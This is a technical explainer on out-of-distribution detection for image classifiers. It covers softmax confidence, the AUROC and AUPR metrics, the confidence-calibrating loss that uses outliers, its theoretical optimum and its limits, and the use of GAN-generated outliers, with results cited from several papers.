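# Out-of-distribution detection with Dirichlet prior networks and confidence-calibrating training losses

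## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It is most clearly needed for classifiers, neural networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, because a classifier assigns one of its classes to any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on images of random noise. The network classified every noise image as one of the ten digits, with an average probability of 91% for the chosen digit.

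Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, repeated that figure and proposed addressing the problem during training. Their network is trained on labelled data and on outliers, which are unlabelled inputs that represent unfamiliar ones. A penalty pushes its output on the outliers towards equal probability for every class. Another family of methods trains the network to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. The spread of this distribution can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Both approaches start from an ordinary classifier and change its training loss.

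### From logits to probabilities

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

With three classes, softmax turns the logits (2, 1, 0) into probabilities of roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Weak evidence for every class therefore gives the same output as strong evidence for every class, as long as the gaps between the logits match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats softmax probabilities as relative scores among the known classes, which do not necessarily measure whether the input belongs to any of them. The probabilities must also sum to one,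 so one of the $K$ classes always receives at least $1/K$. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* contrasts this with separate sigmoid outputs, which give one yes-or-no probability per class and can all be low at once.

The exponential in the softmax also makes the probabilities sensitive to the size of the logits. Doubling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this sensitivity as the reason near-uniform outputs are rare even on strange inputs.

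Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y(x)$ over labelled examples, where $y$ is the correct class:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right].$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the source of the training data. The loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.105 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 when that probability is 0.1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recall the standard result that the expected loss reaches its minimum exactly when the outputs equal the true class probabilities given the input. But this expected loss averages only over inputs that $P_{\text{in}}$ can produce, so two networks that agree on every digit have the same loss even if they disagree completely about noise.

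The training objective also doesn't reward a network for keeping the information that would show an input is unfamiliar. RBC Borealis gives the example of a classifier for jungle, desert and snow scenes, which could succeed by keeping only the average colour (green, yellow or white) but would then classify a picture of a white house as snow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier will give a confident answer, however little the airplane resembles either animal.

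### Accept or reject

A detector needs a score $s(x)$, higher for inputs that look familiar, and a threshold $\delta$. It accepts $x$ as in-distribution, meaning drawn from the same source as the labelled training data, if $s(x) \ge \delta$, and rejects it otherwise. Raising $\delta$ makes the detector reject more OOD inputs, but also more in-distribution ones.

The simplest score is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, the maximum probability:

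$$s(x) = \max_k p_k(x).$$

Thresholding a classifier's top probability needs no retraining and no extra data, and most later work uses it as a baseline. The top probability on an OOD input may be far too high, but if it tends to be lower than on in-distribution inputs, a threshold can still separate them.

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change in the inputs. In a covariate shift, the label stays the same, as when a photograph becomes a cartoon, and a user would often prefer a correct answer to a rejection. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen, so every label it can assign is wrong. The methods described below mostly aim to detect semantic shift. Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection, but the two are usually tested differently. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and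 Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that open-set recognition usually holds out some classes of a single dataset as the unknowns, whereas OOD benchmarks typically use a different dataset.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The maximum probability ignores how the rest of the probability spreads over the other classes. Entropy takes all of them into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

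The entropy is 0.39 for the three-class prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, the highest possible value, for the uniform prediction. The vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04, so maximum probability and entropy can rank inputs differently.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

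$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution and $p$ = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) again. Then $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ is 0.93, while $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U)$ is 0.70, which equals $\log 3$ minus the entropy of $p$. If the prediction sharpens to (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ rises to 3.51, while the reverse reaches only 1.08 and can never exceed 1.10. As a training penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ therefore penalizes extreme confidence much more heavily than the reverse does. The divergence adds little as a detection score, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that its results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

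### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of OOD detection because a detector that accepts every input scores high when OOD inputs are rare. Three other measures are common, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier gives five in-distribution images maximum probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five OOD images 0.96, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of in-distribution inputs accepted) against the false positive rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted) at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one. In the toy case, 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 80%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

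**The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate** is the share of OOD inputs rejected when the threshold is set to keep 95% of in-distribution inputs. With five in-distribution images, all five must be kept, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images fall below it, giving a TNR of 40%. Without the in-distribution image at 0.60, the TNR would be 80%, so the measure depends heavily on the least certain in-distribution inputs. Some papers report its complement, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate.

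**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of accepted inputs that really are in-distribution) against recall (another name for the true positive rate). A common estimate goes down the ranking and averages the precision at each in-distribution image. Here the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, which gives an AUPR of 83.5%. With ten copies of each OOD image instead of one, the AUROC and the TNR don't change, but the AUPR falls to 53%. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the base rate of the positive class, so an AUPR means little without that rate. Papers often give two values, one with in-distribution inputs as the positive class and one with OOD inputs as the positive class.

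### The image sets

Most experiments in this literature train on one small-image dataset and test on another.

- MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN, according to its dataset card on Hugging Face, also shows digits, but in colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, split 50,000 to 10,000 between training and testing, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes.
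- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which makes it much harder to classify.
- TinyImageNet supplies 10,000 test images from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.
- LSUN supplies 10,000 test images of ten kinds of scene.

The last two usually appear only as OOD data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cropped or shrank them to 32×32 pixels to match CIFAR, and the shrunken versions became standard. *CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, reports that faulty resizing left artificial noise in these versions, which a crude measure of image smoothness could detect without using what the picture shows. The measure no longer worked once the resizing was fixed. A high score on the faulty versions may therefore be partly due to the noise.

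### Three problems that share the word "confidence"

OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the training distribution. Misclassification detection assumes that it does, and the task is to decide whether the classifier has labelled it wrongly. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a photograph of a shoe is OOD, while a blurred 4 that might be a 9 is in-distribution but may be misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum class probability on both tasks. For detecting misclassified test images, its AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, though the wrong predictions on MNIST still had an average probability of 86%.

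A classifier is calibrated, in the usual sense, if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, Guo and colleagues say that of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. On CIFAR-100, they found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Deep networks are not always overconfident in this way. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which newer architectures, including Vision Transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

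Good calibration on digits does not guarantee sensible confidence on noise. Guo and colleagues assume that test data come from the training distribution, and the definition of calibration hardly makes sense for other data. No digit is the right answer for a noise image, so matching confidence to accuracy would require a top probability of zero, but the largest softmax probability over $K$ classes cannot be below $1/K$.

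Improving OOD detection can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ fitted on held-out data. Liang and colleagues use temperature scaling for OOD detection, with $T = 1000$ and a small adjustment to each image. At that temperature, a ten-class network whose top logit leads all the others by 10 gives a maximum probability of about 0.101, which is far too low to be a sensible estimate of confidence. Yet with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and cropped TinyImageNet as OOD, the method reduced the share of OOD images mistaken for in-distribution from 34.7% to 4.3%.

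Lee and colleagues use "confidence-calibrated" mainly to mean that the network is unconfident on OOD inputs. They measured calibration in the usual sense separately, and their full method improved it somewhat, cutting the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 18.45% to 14.62%.

### How far the maximum probability goes

The results of Hendrycks and Gimpel show how little the average confidence reveals about detection.

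| In-distribution | OOD inputs | Mean top probability on OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scene photographs (SUN) | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |

Although the classifier was 91% confident on the noise images, its scores still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 90%, meaning that a random digit scored higher than a random noise image nine times in ten. Detection could be harder with text. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles separated them from blog posts with an AUROC of only 61%.

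It is odd that the score works at all, since the loss does not train the network to detect unfamiliar inputs. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that its AUROC on image benchmarks is usually 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add just 1 to 5 points. They suggest that the score works partly because training spreads the classes evenly in the network's final layer, which leaves more low-confidence space between them. They also suggest that the network filters for features that distinguish its classes, so an unfamiliar image tends to produce weaker activations in unusual combinations, and both effects lower the top probability. To test the first explanation, they trained networks on three MNIST digits, with the final layer either frozen in various arrangements or trained freely. Accuracy was around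 99.5% in every case, but only the networks with an evenly spread or freely trained final layer detected clothing images well. These effects do not guarantee detection, and in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence can provably approach certainty far from the training data.

A detector can also have a good AUROC and still be useless. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 network had an AUROC of 81.8% against Gaussian noise, but at 95% true positive rate it accepted 95.4% of the noise images. Detection was also poor on larger images. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet with the maximum probability and similar scores, and at the same true positive rate the models accepted more than 60% of OOD inputs on average. They attribute part of this failure to the scores not distinguishing uncertainty about which known class is right (data uncertainty) from uncertainty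 about whether the input is in-distribution (distributional uncertainty). For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects are in-distribution but get uncertain predictions, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues still consider the maximum probability highly competitive with other methods.

The score's performance depends heavily on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and shrunken LSUN images as OOD data, Liang and colleagues got an AUROC of 95.4% from a network that misclassified 4.8% of its test images. Lee and colleagues used the same score and datasets with a network that misclassified about 20%, and got 40.7%, which is worse than guessing.

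## Training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers

To constrain a classifier's output on inputs that its labelled data never contain, Lee and colleagues added a second term to the cross-entropy, computed on outliers. Their confidence loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\right].$$

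Here $P_{\text{out}}$ is the source of the outliers, $U$ is again the uniform distribution, and the outlier weight $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts. With $\gamma = 0$ the loss is plain cross-entropy. Written out, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x)) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) - \log K.$$

Since $\log K$ is a constant, the penalty has the same effect as cross-entropy with a soft label of $1/K$ for every class. Many later papers write the loss that way.

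Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed a closely related "entropic open-set loss", which also trains the network toward maximum entropy on unknown inputs. The uniform target is still in use, but *AOE* (2026) argues that it flattens the differences between a network's class predictions. The paper proposes a milder label for each outlier, the network's own prediction softened by a learned temperature.

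### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of labelled images and a batch of outliers, which are the same size in Lee and colleagues' algorithm. The network computes logits and probabilities for every image in both batches. The loss is the average cross-entropy on the labelled images plus $\gamma$ times the average divergence from uniform on the outliers. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

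For a labelled image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise. For an outlier, it is $\gamma(p_k - 1/K)$. Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and that a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. The divergence is then 1.85. The derivative is 0.81 for the top logit and −0.09 for each of the other nine, so gradient descent lowers the top logit and raises the rest. The derivatives are all zero only when all ten probabilities equal 0.1.

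The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U)$, would barely correct a network that starts out very confident on outliers, because its gradient approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty. For the three-class prediction (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the derivative with respect to the top logit is 0.665 under $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p)$ but 0.014 under $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U)$.

After training, the outliers have done their work. The detector thresholds the maximum probability exactly as it would for an ordinary classifier.

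### The prediction that minimises the loss

Both batches affect the same weights, and some outliers may look much like labelled images, so the two loss terms can favour different outputs for similar inputs. For an idealised network that can give any output at any input, we can calculate exactly what the output should be when the terms conflict.

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the labelled data and the outliers at $x$, let $p(y|x)$ be the true class probabilities there, and write $q(y|x)$ for the network's output, to keep it apart from the true probabilities. Leaving out the constant, the input $x$ contributes

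$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log q(k|x), \qquad w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k|x) + \frac{\gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

to the expected loss. The outputs $q(k|x)$ must sum to one. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when $w_k / q(k|x)$ is the same for every class, so each output is proportional to its weight $w_k$. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and dividing by this total gives

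$$q(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

With ten classes, only one possible label at each point and $\gamma = 1$, the optimal prediction where labelled data and outliers are equally dense is 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each other class. Its loss per unit of density is 1.05, compared with 1.86 for a prediction that gives the correct class 0.9 and 2.30 for a uniform prediction. The optimal probability for the correct class falls to 0.19 where outliers are nine times as dense as labelled data, and rises to 0.91 where they are a ninth as dense.

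Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers. They write it as a mixture:

$$q(y|x) = r(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \gamma\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The quantity $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the labelled data's source, if one draws inputs from the two sources in the ratio $1 : \gamma$. Substituting it into the mixture gives the formula above. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that this formula describes the limit of perfect training. Real networks may approach that limit very slowly, and their architecture also affects what they learn.

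Doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect on the optimum as doubling the density of outliers everywhere. Changing $\gamma$ can also change which of two inputs has the higher top probability and so looks more familiar. For example, an input that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, in a region without outliers, gets a top probability of 0.5 whatever the value of $\gamma$. An input whose label is certain, in a region where outliers are four times as dense as labelled data, gets 0.74 at $\gamma = 0.1$ but 0.28 at $\gamma = 1$.

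Bitterwolf and colleagues varied the weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 2. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average share of OOD images accepted at a 95% true positive rate stayed between 14% and 16%. For CIFAR-100, the share fell from 52% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 35% at $\gamma = 1$. The low weights increased it most on house numbers and noise, which ought to be easy to detect.

### A discriminator inside the classifier

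If the label at $x$ is certain, the top probability depends only on $r(x)$, so $r(x)$ can be calculated from it. With ten classes, a top probability of 0.55 means $r = 0.5$. A network that minimises the confidence loss has therefore implicitly learned to distinguish its training data from its training outliers, without a separate output for that task.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that $r(x)$ is exactly what an ordinary two-class discriminator between the labelled data and the outliers would estimate. It is also the best possible detection score if the OOD inputs at test time come from the same source as the outliers. They then show that several methods with different motivations estimate this same quantity, either alone or combined with the class probabilities:

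- A classifier with an extra class for outliers, often called a reject or background class, estimates $1 - r(x)$ as the probability of that class.
- Energy-based detection uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, a quantity that softmax cancels out. Training pushes it up on labelled data and down on outliers, and at the optimum it ranks inputs exactly as $r(x)$ does.
- The confidence loss mixes $r(x)$ with the classifier's certainty. If $m(x)$ is the largest true class probability, the maximum output is $r(x)\,[m(x) - 1/K] + 1/K$.

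With an extra class, the score can also be the largest probability among the $K$ real classes. At the optimum this is the product $r(x)\,m(x)$, which resembles the confidence-loss score but can rank inputs differently. With ten classes again, an input that certainly belongs to the training distribution but is split evenly between two classes scores 0.5 under both formulas. An input whose label is certain but which has $r = 0.48$ has a product score of 0.48 and a confidence-loss score of 0.53. The confidence loss therefore gives somewhat more weight to the classifier's certainty and less to the discriminator.

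Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods in practice by training the same network with each one, using nearly nine million varied photographs from OpenImages as outliers. The middle two columns of the table below give the share of OOD images accepted at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over seven unseen test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. The last column gives the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier against CIFAR-100 images, which look similar but belong to other classes.

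| Method and score | CIFAR-10, OOD accepted | CIFAR-100, OOD accepted | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy, maximum probability | 53.0% | 67.6% | 89.6% |
| Confidence loss, maximum probability | 15.2% | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| Extra class, $r$ | 18.8% | 31.1% | 79.6% |
| Extra class, $r \cdot m$ | 16.5% | 33.3% | 90.5% |
| Energy | 18.6% | 35.9% | 76.9% |
| Discriminator sharing the classifier's layers, $r$ | 19.6% | 31.9% | 68.3% |
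| The same discriminator with its classifier, $r \cdot m$ | 16.0% | 33.0% | 89.7% |

All the outlier-trained methods beat plain cross-entropy by a wide margin on average, and the differences among them are small. But on CIFAR-100 images, shown in the last column, the confidence loss did barely better than plain cross-entropy, and the discriminator on its own did much worse. Training on OpenImages did little to help the discriminator detect images so similar to the training data, so any success the combined scores had there must have come mostly from uncertainty between the known classes.

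An explicit discriminator has the practical advantage that it can learn from unlabelled in-distribution images. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, a network with a discriminator that also trained on the unlabelled images classified 86.7% of test images correctly, compared with 72.5% for the confidence loss. Using the product score, it accepted 30% of OOD images on average, compared with 86% for the confidence loss.

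### Ambiguous inputs look the same as unfamiliar ones

The mixture formula also shows a limit of the confidence loss that no choice of outliers or weight can remove. If the known classes are equally likely at $x$, then $p(y|x) = 1/K$, and the output is uniform whatever the value of $r(x)$. The network therefore gives the same output for a common training input whose class is ambiguous as for an input unlike any of its labelled data.

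Partial ambiguity causes the same problem. An output of 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of nine others could come from a clearly labelled kind of image in a region where outliers are just as common. It could also come from a familiar kind of image that belongs to the top class only 55% of the time. The output vectors are identical, so no function of the vector, including maximum probability and entropy, can separate the two cases.

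Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same for every country. Half of each country's training photographs show the common side, and the outliers are pictures of poker chips. The best prediction for the common side is uniform, since the country cannot be identified from it. The confidence loss also trains the classifier to make a uniform prediction for poker chips, so the detector cannot tell the common side of a coin from a chip, although the two look nothing alike.

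An extra class solves the coin problem. Its probability would be near one for chips and near zero for either side of a coin. Even the product score would differ, since with 20 countries it would be 0.05 for the common side and about zero for a chip. The difference between coins and chips is easy to learn, but a classifier trained with the confidence loss has no output that can represent it. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product score as the safest option partly for this reason.

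Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, also criticised training classifiers for high entropy on outliers, because high entropy does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. The right response depends on which kind of input it is. If the input is unfamiliar, it may be worth collecting similar training data, but more data will not remove uncertainty caused by overlapping classes. They instead had the network output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, which can be flat for an unfamiliar input and concentrated around the uniform prediction for an ambiguous one.

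### Where the loss sets no target

Where neither labelled data nor outliers ever occur, both densities are zero and the formula for the optimum becomes 0/0. Any output there gives the same loss, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

Two small experiments with almost the same design had opposite results. Lee and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in the plane, with 100 outliers from a surrounding square that reached 20 units from the centre in each direction. The network was confident only near the clusters and remained uncertain across a much larger square that reached 50 units. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also used two clusters and a network of the same size, but placed the outliers close around the clusters. Their network was highly confident at many points far away.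 When they drew outliers from the whole of the large square, the confidence loss worked well.

Vernekar and colleagues found that an extra reject class handled the distant points correctly even when all the outliers lay close to the data. However, the loss for an extra class doesn't set a target in empty regions either, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this result.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend drawing outliers from a source with nonzero density over the whole input space, so that $r(x)$ at least exists for every possible input. Uniform random noise meets this condition, but a discriminator they trained to separate CIFAR-10 from such noise was useless for nearly everything else. Its AUROC was 100% on noise, 47% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on LSUN. Random pixels are so unlikely to form anything like a photograph that training never constrained the network on photographs of other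 things. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) instead builds explicit models of the in-distribution and outlier densities into the classifier. Controlling those densities far from the training data makes it possible to guarantee low confidence there, which the confidence loss alone cannot do.

### Lee and colleagues' results

Lee and colleagues tested the confidence loss on VGG-13, a 13-layer image network, using the maximum class probability as the detection score. They trained one pair of networks to classify SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers in the confidence loss, and another pair with the datasets swapped.

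| Labelled data | Outliers | OOD test set | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 61.8% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 46.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 39.6% | 31.8% |
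| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 40.7% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 14.1% |

When the labelled data were images of house numbers, detection became almost perfect, even for kinds of images absent from training. When the labelled and outlier datasets were swapped, detection worked only on images from the dataset that supplied the training outliers. On TinyImageNet and LSUN, detection was already worse than guessing without the confidence loss, and adding the loss reduced it further.

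This asymmetry makes sense if the network has learned to discriminate between the two training datasets. When it is trained to classify house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it can learn what house numbers look like and treat everything else as an outlier, including the varied photographs in TinyImageNet and LSUN. When the datasets are swapped, it only needs to recognise digits to identify the outliers. Photographs of churches or bedrooms contain no digits, so this training doesn't teach the network to be uncertain about them.

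Some of the gains might be smaller with another network, because the plain VGG-13 had low scores to begin with. Lee and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an older network, whose AUROC for SVHN against LSUN was already 89.8% with cross-entropy. The confidence loss again raised it to 100.0%. AlexNet also showed the same failure as VGG-13. With CIFAR-10 as the labelled data and SVHN as outliers, the confidence loss lowered its AUROC from 59.2% to 52.1% on TinyImageNet and from 49.6% to 13.5% on noise.

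The "unseen" datasets supplied no outliers for the loss, but they did influence the settings. Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune the outlier weight (from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1), the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported the best test result for each method. Someone who deploys a detector would not usually have 1,000 examples of the inputs that will turn up later. The near-perfect SVHN results are therefore a little less impressive, and the CIFAR-10 failure is more striking because it occurred despite the tuning.

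### The effect on accuracy

In theory, pulling some predictions towards uniform need not harm classification. The optimum shrinks all the class probabilities towards $1/K$ by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged wherever labelled data occur, so an ideal network would choose the same class as before. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that VGG-13's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues, using a stronger network and OpenImages as outliers, saw accuracy change by about a tenth of a percentage point.

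However, the argument covers only inputs like the labelled data. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of loss, using TinyImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of their tests for unknown classes, but accuracy fell significantly on ordinary test images and by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad range of unusual images may also make it worse at classifying unusual images of the classes it knows.

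### Why house numbers made poor outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the failed combination of CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers, using a network that classified about 95% of test images correctly. The confidence loss again reached an AUROC of 100% on SVHN. It changed little on most other photographs, including LSUN classrooms (91.6% to 91.7%), CIFAR-100 (87.8% to 88.3%) and OpenImages (83.2% to 83.0%). It helped more with photographs of faces (79.4% to 83.6%) and smoothed noise (78.3% to 91.2%). Training on house numbers thus doesn't always damage detection on other photographs the way it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but it does little to improve it.

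Methods that rely on the discriminator alone did worse. The discriminator that shared the classifier's layers separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 58% on the other seven datasets, compared with 88% for the confidence loss. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar gap when they gave VGG-13 an extra class for SVHN outliers and used its probability as the score. The AUROC on TinyImageNet was 5.2%, compared with 31.8% for the confidence loss. They blamed overfitting to the outliers. The confidence loss retains uncertainty between known classes in its score, which gives some protection against a poor choice of outliers, though plainly not enough in their own experiment.

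Bitterwolf and colleagues add that the outliers must not differ from the labelled images in some trivial way. For example, if the two sets were resized by different methods, a network can separate them perfectly by the traces of the resizing and learn nothing that carries over to new data. Lee and colleagues concluded that SVHN did not cover the range of images in their tests and switched to a generator that produces outliers close to the labelled data during training.

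## Generating the outliers during training

Lee and colleagues motivated their generator with their two-dimensional experiment. When they trained the network with 100 outliers from a square reaching 20 units from the centre, it was confident only near the two clusters of labelled data. It remained confident over large areas without labelled data around the clusters when they drew the 100 outliers from the whole input space, a square reaching 50 units from the centre.

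The two squares differ mainly in how densely the 100 outliers fill them, with one per 100 square units in the large square and one per 16 in the small one. Lee and colleagues expected that enough outliers from the large square would work equally well. But a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values instead of two, and no practical number of random outliers could fill that space. The researchers therefore trained a second model to produce outliers close to the labelled data.

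### Changing the objective of a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposing aims. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The standard objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

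where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. The discriminator raises this quantity by telling real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by making them harder to tell apart. Ideally, $P_G$ ends up equal to $P_{\text{in}}$ and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything.

A perfect copy of the training data would be useless as a source of outliers. Lee and colleagues therefore added the outlier penalty from the confidence loss to the objective:

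$$\min_G \max_D \; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{in}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

The new term is small when the classifier's prediction $p(x)$ on a generated image is close to uniform, so minimising it moves the generator away from images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The discriminator terms keep the generated images close to the data.

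With ten classes and $\gamma = 1$, each generated image adds $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x)) + \log(1 - D(x))$ to the generator's loss. An image typical of its class, with a top probability of 0.91 and $D = 0.5$, adds 1.85 − 0.69 = 1.16. An image far from the data, with a uniform prediction and $D = 0.01$, adds −0.01. An image at the edge of the data, with a uniform prediction and $D = 0.4$, adds −0.51. The generator therefore achieves a lower loss at the edge than in the other two cases, provided that the classifier is already uncertain there.

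### The alternating algorithm

The generator needs an uncertain classifier, and the classifier needs outliers to become uncertain. Lee and colleagues train all three networks together and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and a batch of training images. Adjust the discriminator to increase the average of $\log D$ on the training images plus $\log(1 - D)$ on the generated ones.
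2. Draw new random vectors. Adjust the generator to decrease the average of $\log(1 - D)$ plus $\gamma$ times the divergence from uniform. The gradient of the divergence passes back through the classifier to the pixels, and from there into the generator, while the classifier's own weights stay fixed.
3. Draw random vectors again, along with a batch of labelled images. Adjust the classifier to decrease the confidence loss, with the generated images as outliers.

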